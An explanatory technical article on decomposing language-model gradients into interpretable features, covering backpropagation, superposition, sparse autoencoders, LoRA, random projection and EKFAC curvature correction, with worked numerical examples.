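# Decomposing gradients into interpretable features in neural networks

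## What a gradient is and what it means to split one

Gradient decomposition is part of interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each of a network's internal settings would raise or lower its error on some piece of data. Training computes a gradient and adjusts the settings to reduce the error, many thousands of times over. A modern language model's gradient can have billions of entries, and a single entry means little to a reader. Decomposition methods rewrite the gradient as a sum of a few pieces, in the hope that a person can name what each one does, such as improving arithmetic or making the model answer in bulleted lists.

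### From weights to gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps, most of which multiply a vector by a matrix. The entries of those matrices are the network's weights. Training changes the weights, and afterward they stay the same for every input. The vectors passed between steps are the activations, which depend on the input. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes a vector for each token through its layers, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

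The loss is a single number that measures how poor a prediction was. For language models, it is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01.

The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. If the slope for some weight is 3, then raising that weight by a tiny amount raises the loss by about three times that amount. Gradient descent, the basic training method, therefore moves every weight a short way against its slope:

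$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the slopes before applying them, so the parameter update, the actual change to the weights, may not point exactly along the gradient.

### One layer worked through

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, has two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the layers and computes the loss. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes how sensitive the loss is to changes in each layer's output. For one layer and one token, this sensitivity is the backward vector $\delta$, also called the vector-Jacobian product (VJP).

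Take a layer that computes $z = xW$, where the input $x$ is a row of $m$ numbers, the output $z$ is a row of $n$ numbers, and $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Entry $j$ of the output is

$$z_j = x_1 W_{1j} + x_2 W_{2j} + \dots + x_m W_{mj}$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ appears in $z_j$ and in no other output, and there $x_i$ multiplies it. A small nudge to $W_{ij}$ thus moves $z_j$ by $x_i$ times the nudge, and the loss by $\delta_j$ times that, since $\delta_j$ is by definition the slope of the loss with respect to $z_j$. Hence

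$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = x_i \, \delta_j, \qquad \text{or for the whole matrix} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^{\top}\delta$$

A matrix whose entries are the products of each entry of one vector with each entry of another, as here, is called an outer product. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) bases its interpretation of language-model gradients on outer products, because they replace a matrix of perhaps millions of entries with two vectors.

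At the top of a language model that uses softmax and the logarithmic loss, the backward vector's entry for the correct token is that token's probability minus 1, and its entry for any other token is that token's probability. For an earlier layer, the backward pass multiplies the backward vector of the layer above by the transpose of that layer's weights, and by the slope of any activation function in between.

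Suppose a vocabulary of two words to which the model gives equal probability, the first word being correct. The backward vector is then $(-0.5, 0.5)$. If the layer's input was $x = (1, 2)$, the gradient is

$$x^{\top}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second input is twice as large as the first, so the slopes in its row are twice as steep. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ adds 0.05 and −0.05 to the first row of weights and 0.1 and −0.1 to the second. With the same $x$, the correct word's score is now 0.25 higher and the wrong word's score is 0.25 lower. The probability of the correct word rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. This is a fall of 0.22, close to the 0.25 calculated from the slopes. With $\eta = 1$, the same calculation gives a fall of 2.5, but the loss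 starts at 0.69 and cannot go below zero. A gradient gives an accurate estimate of the change in loss only for small steps, and the same limit applies to each piece of a gradient.

Now add a second token, with input $(1, 0)$, for which the other word is correct and the model is again evenly split. Its backward vector is $(0.5, -0.5)$ and its matrix has rows $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0, 0)$. The layer uses the same weights for both tokens, so the two matrices add up:

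$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The slopes for the first input have cancelled to zero in the total, which hides the fact that each token on its own would have changed those weights, in opposite directions. Training normally averages over a batch of many documents, which hides far more. Decomposition methods therefore usually start from the per-example gradient, computed on one token, one document or one pair of examples before any averaging. The gradient from a single document of $n$ tokens is still a sum of $n$ outer products, so its rank is at most $n$, as Katz and colleagues prove.

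### Gradients and activations compared

The gradient is the outer product of the layer's activation $x$ and a backward vector that depends on the loss. The activation is part of what the network computes on an example and does not depend on the correct answer, whereas the gradient describes what training on that example would change. If the model had already given the correct word probability 1, the backward vector and the gradient would be zero, but $x$ would still be $(1, 2)$.

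*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to select mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The method chooses problems by their gradients, then uses activations to sort the chosen problems into batches. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of its group. When every attempt at a problem fails, none beats the average and the gradient is exactly zero, even though the problem still produces plenty of activations in the model. Selecting by gradient would therefore have discarded problems that the model could not yet solve, so the method needed a separate rule to put them back. A gradient captures how a particular training procedure would change the model in response to an example at its present weights, which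 may not be all the model could learn from that example.

The choice of loss therefore affects what a decomposition shows. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) uses the ordinary prediction loss on whole documents. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses a loss that doesn't require a correct answer. It measures the distance between the model's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input, and its gradient shows which weights to change to bring the two outputs closer together. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey work with weights because, in their view, activations reveal the features a network has extracted but little about how it extracted them.

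### Features and superposition

Splitting a vector means writing it as a sum of other vectors. Some splits follow directly from how the gradient is computed. One is the split by token above, which is exact. Another comes from the loss, with one part of the gradient raising the score of the correct token and the other lowering the scores of the rest. In the worked example, these parts are the left and right columns of the matrix. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* uses this split to study how training slows down. It reports that the two parts come to oppose each other over training, so that reducing the loss along one increases it along the other.

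Neither split gives pieces with a meaning such as "improves arithmetic". Any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many other ways, so a method needs a criterion for what makes a good piece. Most methods in this field use the criterion from work on activations, where a good piece is a feature.

Researchers have had trouble defining "feature." In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first is any function of the input, but then a blend of "cat" and "car" counts as much as either one. The second is any property that people understand, but a network could discover a property that nobody understands yet. They settle, loosely, on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote one neuron (one coordinate of an activation vector), and admit that this is slightly circular. For practical work on gradients, it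 is enough to define a feature as a direction in a network's internal space that stands for something a person can name. "Component" is the neutral word for any direction a method returns, nameable or not.

Decomposition would be trivial if each feature had its own neuron, but features often don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

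Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, using a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The stored features then interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature also registers at about 31% of its strength along each neighbour. This interference does less harm when features are rare, because they seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step after storage can filter out some of it.

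A later study of the same toy network, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), separates the cases by $r$, the number of features the network effectively represents. Let $m$ be the width of the network and $n$ the number of features in the data. When $r \le m$, the directions can stay perpendicular. When $m < r < n$, they must overlap and some features are still missing. When $r = n$, the network represents every feature. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far results from the toy network carry over to large networks. Even so, a procedure that returns only perpendicular directions can find at most two of the five in the pentagon.

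### Sparse dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Sparse dictionary learning was designed for this situation. It looks for a set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_K$, possibly many more than there are dimensions, such that each data vector $v$ is close to a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$v \approx \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j \, d_j, \qquad \text{with most of the } a_j \text{ equal to zero}$$

The set of directions is the sparse dictionary, and the weights $a_j$, which differ for each data vector, are the coefficients. Infinitely many sums can equal the same vector, and sparsity determines which one is chosen. For example, suppose the dictionary holds $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, and $v$ is $(3, 3)$. Three times the first direction plus three times the second equals $v$ exactly. The third direction times 4.24 also equals $v$, up to rounding, and the method selects this solution because it uses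 one direction instead of two.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder multiplies $v$ by a matrix, adds a constant and sets every negative result to zero, which yields the coefficients. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by its direction and adds up the results, usually with a constant vector on top, to give a reconstruction $\hat v$. Training minimises

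$$\lVert v - \hat v \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j \lVert d_j \rVert$$

where the first term punishes a bad reconstruction, the second punishes the use of many directions, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Bricken and colleagues chose this over more exact algorithms partly because it copes with very large datasets; they trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself has no means of reading.

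*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from the AI company Anthropic, using dictionaries of up to 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many had clear meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing their strength changed the model's behaviour to match. But 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, and the researchers had no rigorous way to check whether the model computes with the features they found.

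That last doubt has since grown. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy and argues that some familiar SAE results come from the method's own assumptions. For example, dictionary learning necessarily splits up a hierarchy of concepts, however the network uses them. Bricken and colleagues had already left open whether networks are made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. The same caution applies when $v$ is a gradient. The formula doesn't require $v$ to be an activation, and Rosser's atoms, the directions in a sparse dictionary of gradients, come from using per-document gradients instead.

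### LoRA

Size is the practical obstacle. A full gradient has one entry per weight, and thousands of them for a model with billions of weights would fill any ordinary computer. Many studies get round this by working with models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower dataset) through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it:

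$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is very small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $A$ starts out random and $B$ starts at zero, so the correction $BA$ is zero at first. In Rosser's experiment on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with about four billion weights, each document's gradient has 2.2 million entries.

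A LoRA gradient is a compressed view of the full one. Write $G$ for $\partial L / \partial W$. The chain rule then gives, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^{\top} G$$

At the start of training, the gradient for $A$ is therefore zero, and the gradient for $B$ is $G$ multiplied by a random matrix. Later, both depend on the values $A$ and $B$ have reached in training.

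A decomposition of LoRA gradients is safest read as a description of a LoRA run, because LoRA and full fine-tuning can differ in both performance and the weights they produce. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the data exceed its capacity. LoRA also does worse when applied only to the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, as in Rosser's set-up, than when it covers the other layers too. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so equal performance does not show that the same thing changed inside the model.

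### What a decomposition can answer

Researchers can split the gradient of a single example to study what the network would learn from that text at its current weights. Katz and colleagues, for instance, take the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", set "Paris" as the answer, and examine the vectors that make up the resulting gradient. Such an analysis has little to estimate because the weights are fixed and the mathematics is exact, but its results may not hold for other examples.

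With a whole dataset, the aim is to find what many examples have in common. Rosser argues that a model learns arithmetic because many sums push the weights in a similar direction, rather than from any one sum. Finding that direction is a statistical problem, and the answer depends on the sample, how the gradients were scaled and the method. Gradients taken at one setting of the weights show how each document would change the model from there, so any claim about what the model has already learned from the dataset is an inference.

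Finally, a training run leaves a total change in the weights, which is the sum of thousands of updates, each computed at slightly different weights. In a LoRA run, the product $BA$ is that total. In other runs, someone has to save copies of the weights or record the updates during training. The forum post *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes recording the updates to a three-layer language model with 12.2 million weights. The log, which traced changes back to single training examples, took up about 882 gigabytes. It showed a neuron whose weights jumped when the word "war" appeared in the training text. A sample had 232 places where the model predicted "war" with the neuron intact, with it removed, or both. Removing the neuron changed the prediction in 56% of them. The neuron did not stand out in the activations for "war", but that comparison covered only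 the average activations of single neurons. Nobody tried an SAE on the activations, so it is unclear how much of this they could have shown.

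## Collecting gradients and making them comparable

A decomposition normally starts from a table of gradients with one row per example and one column per weight. The researcher chooses the loss, how much text each row covers and which weights to include. The table is often too big to store, and a few directions with large gradients tend to dominate it, so most pipelines also compress and rescale the rows.

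### The choice of loss

The ordinary prediction loss works well for studying what a dataset teaches a model, because its gradient shows what training on a text would change. When a fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and an answer, as most do, researchers compute the loss only on the answer, which is also how fine-tuning computes it.

Such a gradient may reflect the form of the answer. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice of four letters, and JSON. They compared the gradients of these 35 datasets by cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). Datasets that shared a format but came from different benchmarks had a similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise in the individual gradients.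 The same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a similarity of about 0. Gradients may therefore cluster because they share an answer format, so a label such as "classification" needs to be checked on data where task and format vary separately. The experiment covered only English question answering, and the effect could be weaker for long, free-form answers.

Chrisman and colleagues instead use the distance between the model's output and a reference, which is its output on another example. The gradient of this loss shows which weights the output depends on, whether or not the output is correct. The reference has to differ from the model's own output, because the distance from an output to itself is at its minimum and has a gradient of zero. Chrisman and colleagues also considered two other references: a uniform output, which ignores what the model's outputs normally look like, and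 the average output, which can blur correlations between outputs. All three seemed to work in early trials on toy models, though nobody compared them rigorously.

### The amount of text in one gradient

Suppose a network has three weights and two documents have the gradients $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$. Their sum is

$$(1, 0, 1) + (1, 0, -1) = (2, 0, 0)$$

If two documents have gradients $(1, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, -5)$, their sum is $(2, 0, 0)$. The sum keeps the first weight's gradient, which is the same for both documents, but the third weight's gradients cancel, and only those differ between the documents. They cannot be recovered from the sum, because $(1, 0, x)$ and $(1, 0, -x)$ have the same sum for every $x$. A batch gradient therefore describes only the batch as a whole.

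Gradients from different tokens can also cancel when they are combined into a document gradient, as in the previous section's worked example. Single-token gradients avoid this and can show which word caused a change, but they need a row for every token. A document gradient is usually better for finding texts that have similar training effects. Chrisman and colleagues' loss compares two outputs, so each gradient belongs to a pair and describes the difference between them. To judge how much a component matters for one input, they pair that input with many references and average the size of the effect, ignoring its sign so that opposite effects cannot cancel.

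Document gradients also vary in size. If the loss is a sum over tokens, a long document tends to have a larger gradient than a short one. Kim and colleagues average over the answer tokens and compare only directions, and Rosser scales every gradient to unit norm. Such scaling stops long texts from dominating, but it also gives a text that the model already predicts almost perfectly the same weight as one it predicts badly, even though the first text's tiny gradient may be mostly noise.

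A training step is the right unit for asking what changed at a given moment, but the optimiser has a hand in it too. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ for past gradients and $v$ for past squared gradients. Given a new gradient $g$, it computes

$$m' = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v' = \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2, \qquad \text{step} = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m'}{\sqrt{\hat v'} + \epsilon}$$

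The hats mark a correction that matters only early in training, when the averages have just started from zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if late in training, with the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, we have $m = (0, 0.5)$, $v = (100, 1)$ and a new gradient of $(10, 1)$, then $m'$ is $(1, 0.55)$, $v'$ is still $(100, 1)$, and the ratio that sets the step is $(0.1, 0.55)$. The gradient is ten times larger for the first weight, yet Adam moves the second weight 5.5 times as far. This is partly because of the division by $\sqrt{v'}$ and partly because of momentum, the part of $m'$ carried over from earlier batches.

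*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for tracing model behaviour to training data, applies Adam's formula to one example at a time to find the step that example would have caused on its own. These single-example steps all contain the same momentum, so they do not add up to the real step, and they can look alike even when the gradients differ. For example, the gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ pull the second weight in opposite directions, but their ratios, $(0.1, 0.55)$ and $(0.1, 0.35)$, have a cosine similarity of over 0.99. Subtracting the shared momentum, $(0, 0.45)$, leaves $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.1)$, which are perpendicular. Anyone who decomposes Adam steps to find differences between examples should make this subtraction first.

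### The weights to include

Gradients with respect to all the weights of a large model take too much computation and memory for most studies. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) included only the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately and hold most of a transformer's weights. They accepted that this probably misses some effects. Kim and colleagues left out the tables that convert between words and vectors, so that two answers would not look similar just because they contained the same words. Gradients with respect to LoRA weights show only what the adapter would learn.

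A gradient restricted to one block of layers supports conclusions only about that block. Grosse and colleagues estimated how strongly training texts influenced a model's outputs and found that, on average, the influence was spread about evenly across the layers. However, in the lower and upper layers, influential texts tended to share words with the output, while in the middle layers the connection was more abstract. Decomposing only the last few layers could therefore yield mostly word-level components, even if the model had also learned something more general.

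Some work on image generators takes the gradient with respect to an input embedding, the vector that represents a piece of the prompt. The weights stay fixed, so the components describe ways to change the prompt and don't show how the model learns.

### Methods that use gradients to choose activation features

Two methods with similar names, g-SAE and GradSAE, work on activations. They use gradients to help decide which activation features matter, but don't decompose the gradients.

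g-SAE changes how a sparse autoencoder learns. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, start from a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation vector and sets the others to zero. They rank the coefficients by

$$a_j + \beta\, a_j \, \lvert d_j \cdot \delta \rvert$$

where $a_j$ is the coefficient of direction $d_j$, $\delta$ is the backward vector and $\beta$ is a constant, here 100,000. The product $d_j \cdot \delta$ is the slope of the loss along the direction, so a weakly active feature that strongly affects the loss can win a place among the $k$. The autoencoder still trains to reconstruct activations.

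On a middle layer of GPT-2 small, the researchers added single directions to the activations and measured the probability of the words most associated with each one. On average, the g-SAE directions raised that probability more than five times as much as directions from an ordinary TopK autoencoder, and they raised the probability of unrelated words less. Much of the gain came from having fewer directions with no effect. Three people, who didn't know which autoencoder each feature came from, rated the two kinds about equally interpretable. All the experiments used GPT-2 models, and the steering test measured only the probability of single words.

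GradSAE uses a pretrained autoencoder without changing it. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) score each feature on a given input by multiplying its coefficient by the gradient of the model's output score with respect to that coefficient. The product approximates how much the output score would change if the coefficient were zero. They tested the method on reading-comprehension questions that Google's language model Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. Removing the ten highest-scoring features reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 100% to 51%, while removing ten features chosen by activation alone reduced it only to 92%. To test steering, they replaced the top ten features with those from another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer 8% of the time, compared with 5% when features were chosen by activation alone.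 The score seems much better at finding features the model needs to answer correctly than features that can steer its answer.

Both methods produce directions in activation space. These directions show which features the model uses for a prediction, and how strongly, but not how training on the example would change the weights.

### Storage and random projection

Rosser's 5,000 document gradients, at 2.2 million entries each, take 44 GB in the usual 32-bit format. That is more memory than many graphics cards have, and the gradients cover only a small LoRA adapter. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that a single gradient of a 32-billion-weight model takes about 62 GB even in 16-bit format. Five thousand of those would need 312 TB.

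The outer-product structure saves space for short texts without losing information. For a document of $T$ tokens and a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, a library can store the $T$ activations and $T$ backward vectors, which take $T(m+n)$ numbers, instead of the $mn$ entries of the gradient. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this takes less space whenever the document has fewer than 2,048 tokens. The stored vectors also allow exact comparisons, because the dot product of two token gradients equals the dot product of their activations times that of their backward vectors. For the two tokens in the previous section's worked example, with activations $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$ and backward vectors $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, this gives $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$, the same as multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing documents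 requires this calculation for every pair of tokens, so the advantage becomes a disadvantage for long texts.

Random projection gives up exactness for a much smaller record. To shrink a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries to $k$ numbers, draw a matrix $P$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, whose entries are random with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, and store $Pg$. Averaged over many draws, $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix, so

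$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Pg)\cdot(Ph)\big] = g^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[P^{\top}P\big]\,h = g \cdot h$$

for any second gradient $h$. The similarities between gradients thus survive on average, although any one draw has an error. For two perpendicular gradients of length one, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.03 when $k$ is 1,000.

For a large layer, $P$ would itself be enormous. Methods for language models therefore project the two vectors in the outer product separately:

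1. Multiply each token's activation by a small random matrix, which leaves, say, 32 numbers.
2. Multiply its backward vector by another random matrix, which leaves another 32.
3. Take the outer product of the two short vectors, a 32 by 32 matrix, and add up these matrices over the tokens.

The full gradient never exists in memory, because the activations and backward vectors are projected separately. *LoRIF* (2026), a method for finding the training examples behind a model's outputs, approximates each resulting 32 × 32 matrix by a few outer products. With one outer product, each layer needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this setting to trace a model's loss of safety back to its training data. Projecting the activations and backward vectors separately reduces accuracy. If two tokens have the same activation and perpendicular backward vectors, the comparison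 depends on only 32 random numbers per vector, and the typical error is about 0.18 even with all 1,024 products stored.

Random projection preserves similarity well enough for grouping gradients, but it makes components harder to name, because a direction in the projected space does not correspond to a definite change in the model's weights. To recover such a change, a researcher can write the component as a weighted sum of the documents' projected gradients, then recompute the full gradients and sum them with the same coefficients.

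### Curvature and preconditioning

Suppose two documents have the gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. They disagree about the second weight, but the first entry is so much larger that their cosine similarity is 0.98:

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

If every document's gradient has a large entry for the first weight, a decomposition will use its first component on that weight and may never capture the second weight.

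Preconditioning corrects for this by using curvature, a measure of how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. If the curvature is 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, dividing each entry by the square root of its curvature, 10 and 1, gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0. The gradients still share their first entry, but it no longer outweighs the difference in the second.

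The raw dot product of 99 predicts how much one small gradient step on the first document would lower the loss on the second. The rescaled dot product of 0 predicts how the second document's loss would change if the first document counted slightly more and training continued until the training loss settled again. The benefit from moving the steep weight would then shrink, because moving it would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Statisticians call the rescaled estimate an influence function. It is only a local approximation, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

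For language models, the usual stand-in for curvature is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[g\, g^{\top}\big]$$

Here $g$, written as a column, is the gradient for an input from the data, with the next token drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities. The diagonal entries of $F$ are mean squared slopes. A small case shows why a squared slope can measure curvature. Let a model choose between two words, with a single weight as the score of the first word, and let $p$ be that word's probability. The slope of the loss is $p - 1$ if the first word comes next and $p$ if the second does. The mean square is

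$$p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p\,(1-p)$$

and this is exactly the second derivative of the loss, the textbook measure of curvature. For a whole network the match is less complete, since the Fisher matrix leaves out the bending of the network's own response to its weights.

Drawing the next token at random, rather than taking it from the data, affects the result. If $p$ is 0.99 and the first word always comes next in the data, using the real next word gives a mean squared slope of 0.0001, about a hundredth of the curvature, which is 0.0099. Grosse and colleagues warn that the version with real labels, the "empirical Fisher", has less favourable properties than the true Fisher.

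### EKFAC step by step

For Rosser's 2.2 million LoRA weights, the Fisher matrix would have 4.8 trillion entries and take up about 19 TB. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EKFAC) is the standard way to avoid storing the full matrix. It relies on the outer-product form of the gradient and works as follows for each layer.

1. Run the model on a sample of the data, draw the next tokens from its own predictions and backpropagate. Average $x^{\top}x$ over tokens to get a matrix $A$ for the activations, and $\delta^{\top}\delta$ to get a matrix $S$ for the backward vectors.
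2. Find the eigenvectors of each matrix. These are perpendicular directions, $u_1, \dots, u_m$ for the activations and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the backward vectors, along which the entries are uncorrelated.
3. Pair every $u_i$ with every $s_j$. Each pair defines a direction in weight space, the outer product $u_i^{\top} s_j$, and together these directions span all the layer's weights.
4. Take the sampled gradient $G$ of each example, summed over its tokens, and compute its coordinate along every pair, $c_{ij} = u_i\, G\, s_j^{\top}$. The average of $c_{ij}^2$ over examples is the curvature $\lambda_{ij}$.
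5. Compute the same coordinates for the gradients to be decomposed, and divide each by $\sqrt{\lambda_{ij} + \epsilon}$. The small constant $\epsilon$, the damping, limits how much any coordinate can grow.

An older method, K-FAC, skips step 4 and multiplies the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$. This product is correct only if activations and backward vectors vary independently. Suppose that along some pair of eigenvectors, half the tokens have an activation of 2 and a backward value of 0, and the other half have 0 and 2. The product of the two values is 0 for every token, so the true curvature is 0. K-FAC averages the squares separately, gets 2 for each, and multiplies them to estimate a curvature of 4.

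Step 4 also accounts for correlations between the gradients of different tokens. As Grosse and colleagues explain, if the tokens in a document of length $T$ have unrelated gradients, the document's curvature is $T$ times that of one token. If the tokens all have the same gradient, it is $T^2$ times. The multiple may be close to $T$ for a direction tied to grammar and close to $T^2$ for one tied to the text's topic, so no single correction factor works for both.

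EKFAC is still an approximation. It treats the layers as unrelated and measures curvature only along the pairs from step 3, which may not line up with the directions that matter. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that correcting the remaining error improves the tracing of outputs to training data, especially for an image-recognition network. For language models, Heo and colleagues kept the EKFAC coordinates with the highest curvature, then ran principal component analysis on the rescaled coordinates to find the directions of greatest variation. This worked better than using the EKFAC directions alone.

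Heo and colleagues also compared this combination with random projection and other ways of compressing gradients. On GPT-2, they tested how well each method predicted the loss after retraining on random halves of the data. Their method, which stores only the sign of each coordinate and a shared scale, did better with 96 KB per example than any rival did with 1,536 KB. Retraining larger models was impractical, so they measured agreement with uncompressed EKFAC instead, which might favour their method because it is built on EKFAC. Their method still did better when they gave two rivals the same curvature estimates. These tests measure how well compressed gradients identify influential documents. That task is related to finding nameable components, but doing well at it does not guarantee finding them.

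### When rescaling amplifies noise

Dividing by the square root of curvature gives every direction roughly the same typical size, even those that contain only noise. If the earlier example had a third weight with a curvature of 0.0001, and both gradients happened to have an entry of 0.01 there, they would become $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1)$ after rescaling. Their cosine similarity would rise from 0 to 0.33 by chance. A real layer may have many thousands of nearly flat directions, which together can outweigh the rest. The problem gets worse when the curvature is estimated from too few examples. If the true value is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0001, every entry in that direction comes out ten times too large.

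Damping reduces the noise but weakens the correction. Heo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to a tenth of the average curvature, which would be about 3.4 in this example. The rescaled gradients are then approximately $(0.98, 0.48, 0.005)$ and $(0.98, -0.48, 0.005)$, with a similarity of 0.62. The noise is almost gone, but the steep first weight has regained much of its dominance. No value of $\epsilon$ is neutral, so a component that appears at only one setting may be an artifact of that setting.

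The order of rescaling and compression also matters. Heo and colleagues applied EKFAC rescaling before compression in two existing methods that normally estimate curvature afterwards, and on a 7-billion-weight model both generally did worse than in their original form. One explanation they suggest is that curvature estimated after compression accounts for how the surviving coordinates vary together. Another common remedy is to drop the flattest directions, as Rosser does by keeping only 50 directions per weight matrix. This removes much of the noise, but also any feature that the model learns mainly through the discarded directions.

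## Projecting gradients onto directions that are already known

A gradient is easier to interpret when compared with directions that already have names. Every language model has one set of these, the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the tokens in its vocabulary. Researchers have built others, such as a direction for sycophancy. Measuring how far a gradient points along a named direction requires no training, and the result is already labeled. However, the measurement cannot reveal a direction that nobody thought to include.

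### The rank of a gradient

Katz and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with the Backward Lens, a method that translates gradients into words. It relies on a lemma, stated without proof in the first section, that the gradient of a weight matrix on a prompt of $n$ tokens has rank at most $n$. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, so every row of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

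For the proof, let token $i$ have the input $x_i$ and the backward vector $\delta_i$ at that matrix. The gradient is then the sum of outer products from the first section:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\top}\delta_i$$

Each row of $x_i^{\top}\delta_i$ is a multiple of $\delta_i$, so this matrix has rank 1, or rank 0 if either vector is zero. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the total gradient has rank at most $n$. The rank is less than $n$ when some of the inputs or backward vectors are linear combinations of the others. The worked example in the first section had two tokens, but its total gradient had rank 1 because the second backward vector was the first multiplied by −1.

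Katz and colleagues measured the rank of gradient matrices in GPT-2 models and Meta's Llama 2 7B. They ran one backward pass on each of 100 prompts from CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that each come with a new answer to teach the model. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the length of the prompt more than 98.5% of the time and was otherwise lower by one or two.

In the last layer, the rank was 1 because the loss in these experiments depends only on the prediction after the final token. Earlier tokens can affect that prediction only through attention, and no attention step follows the last MLP layer, so their backward vectors there are zero. This exception would disappear with a loss on every token, as in ordinary training.

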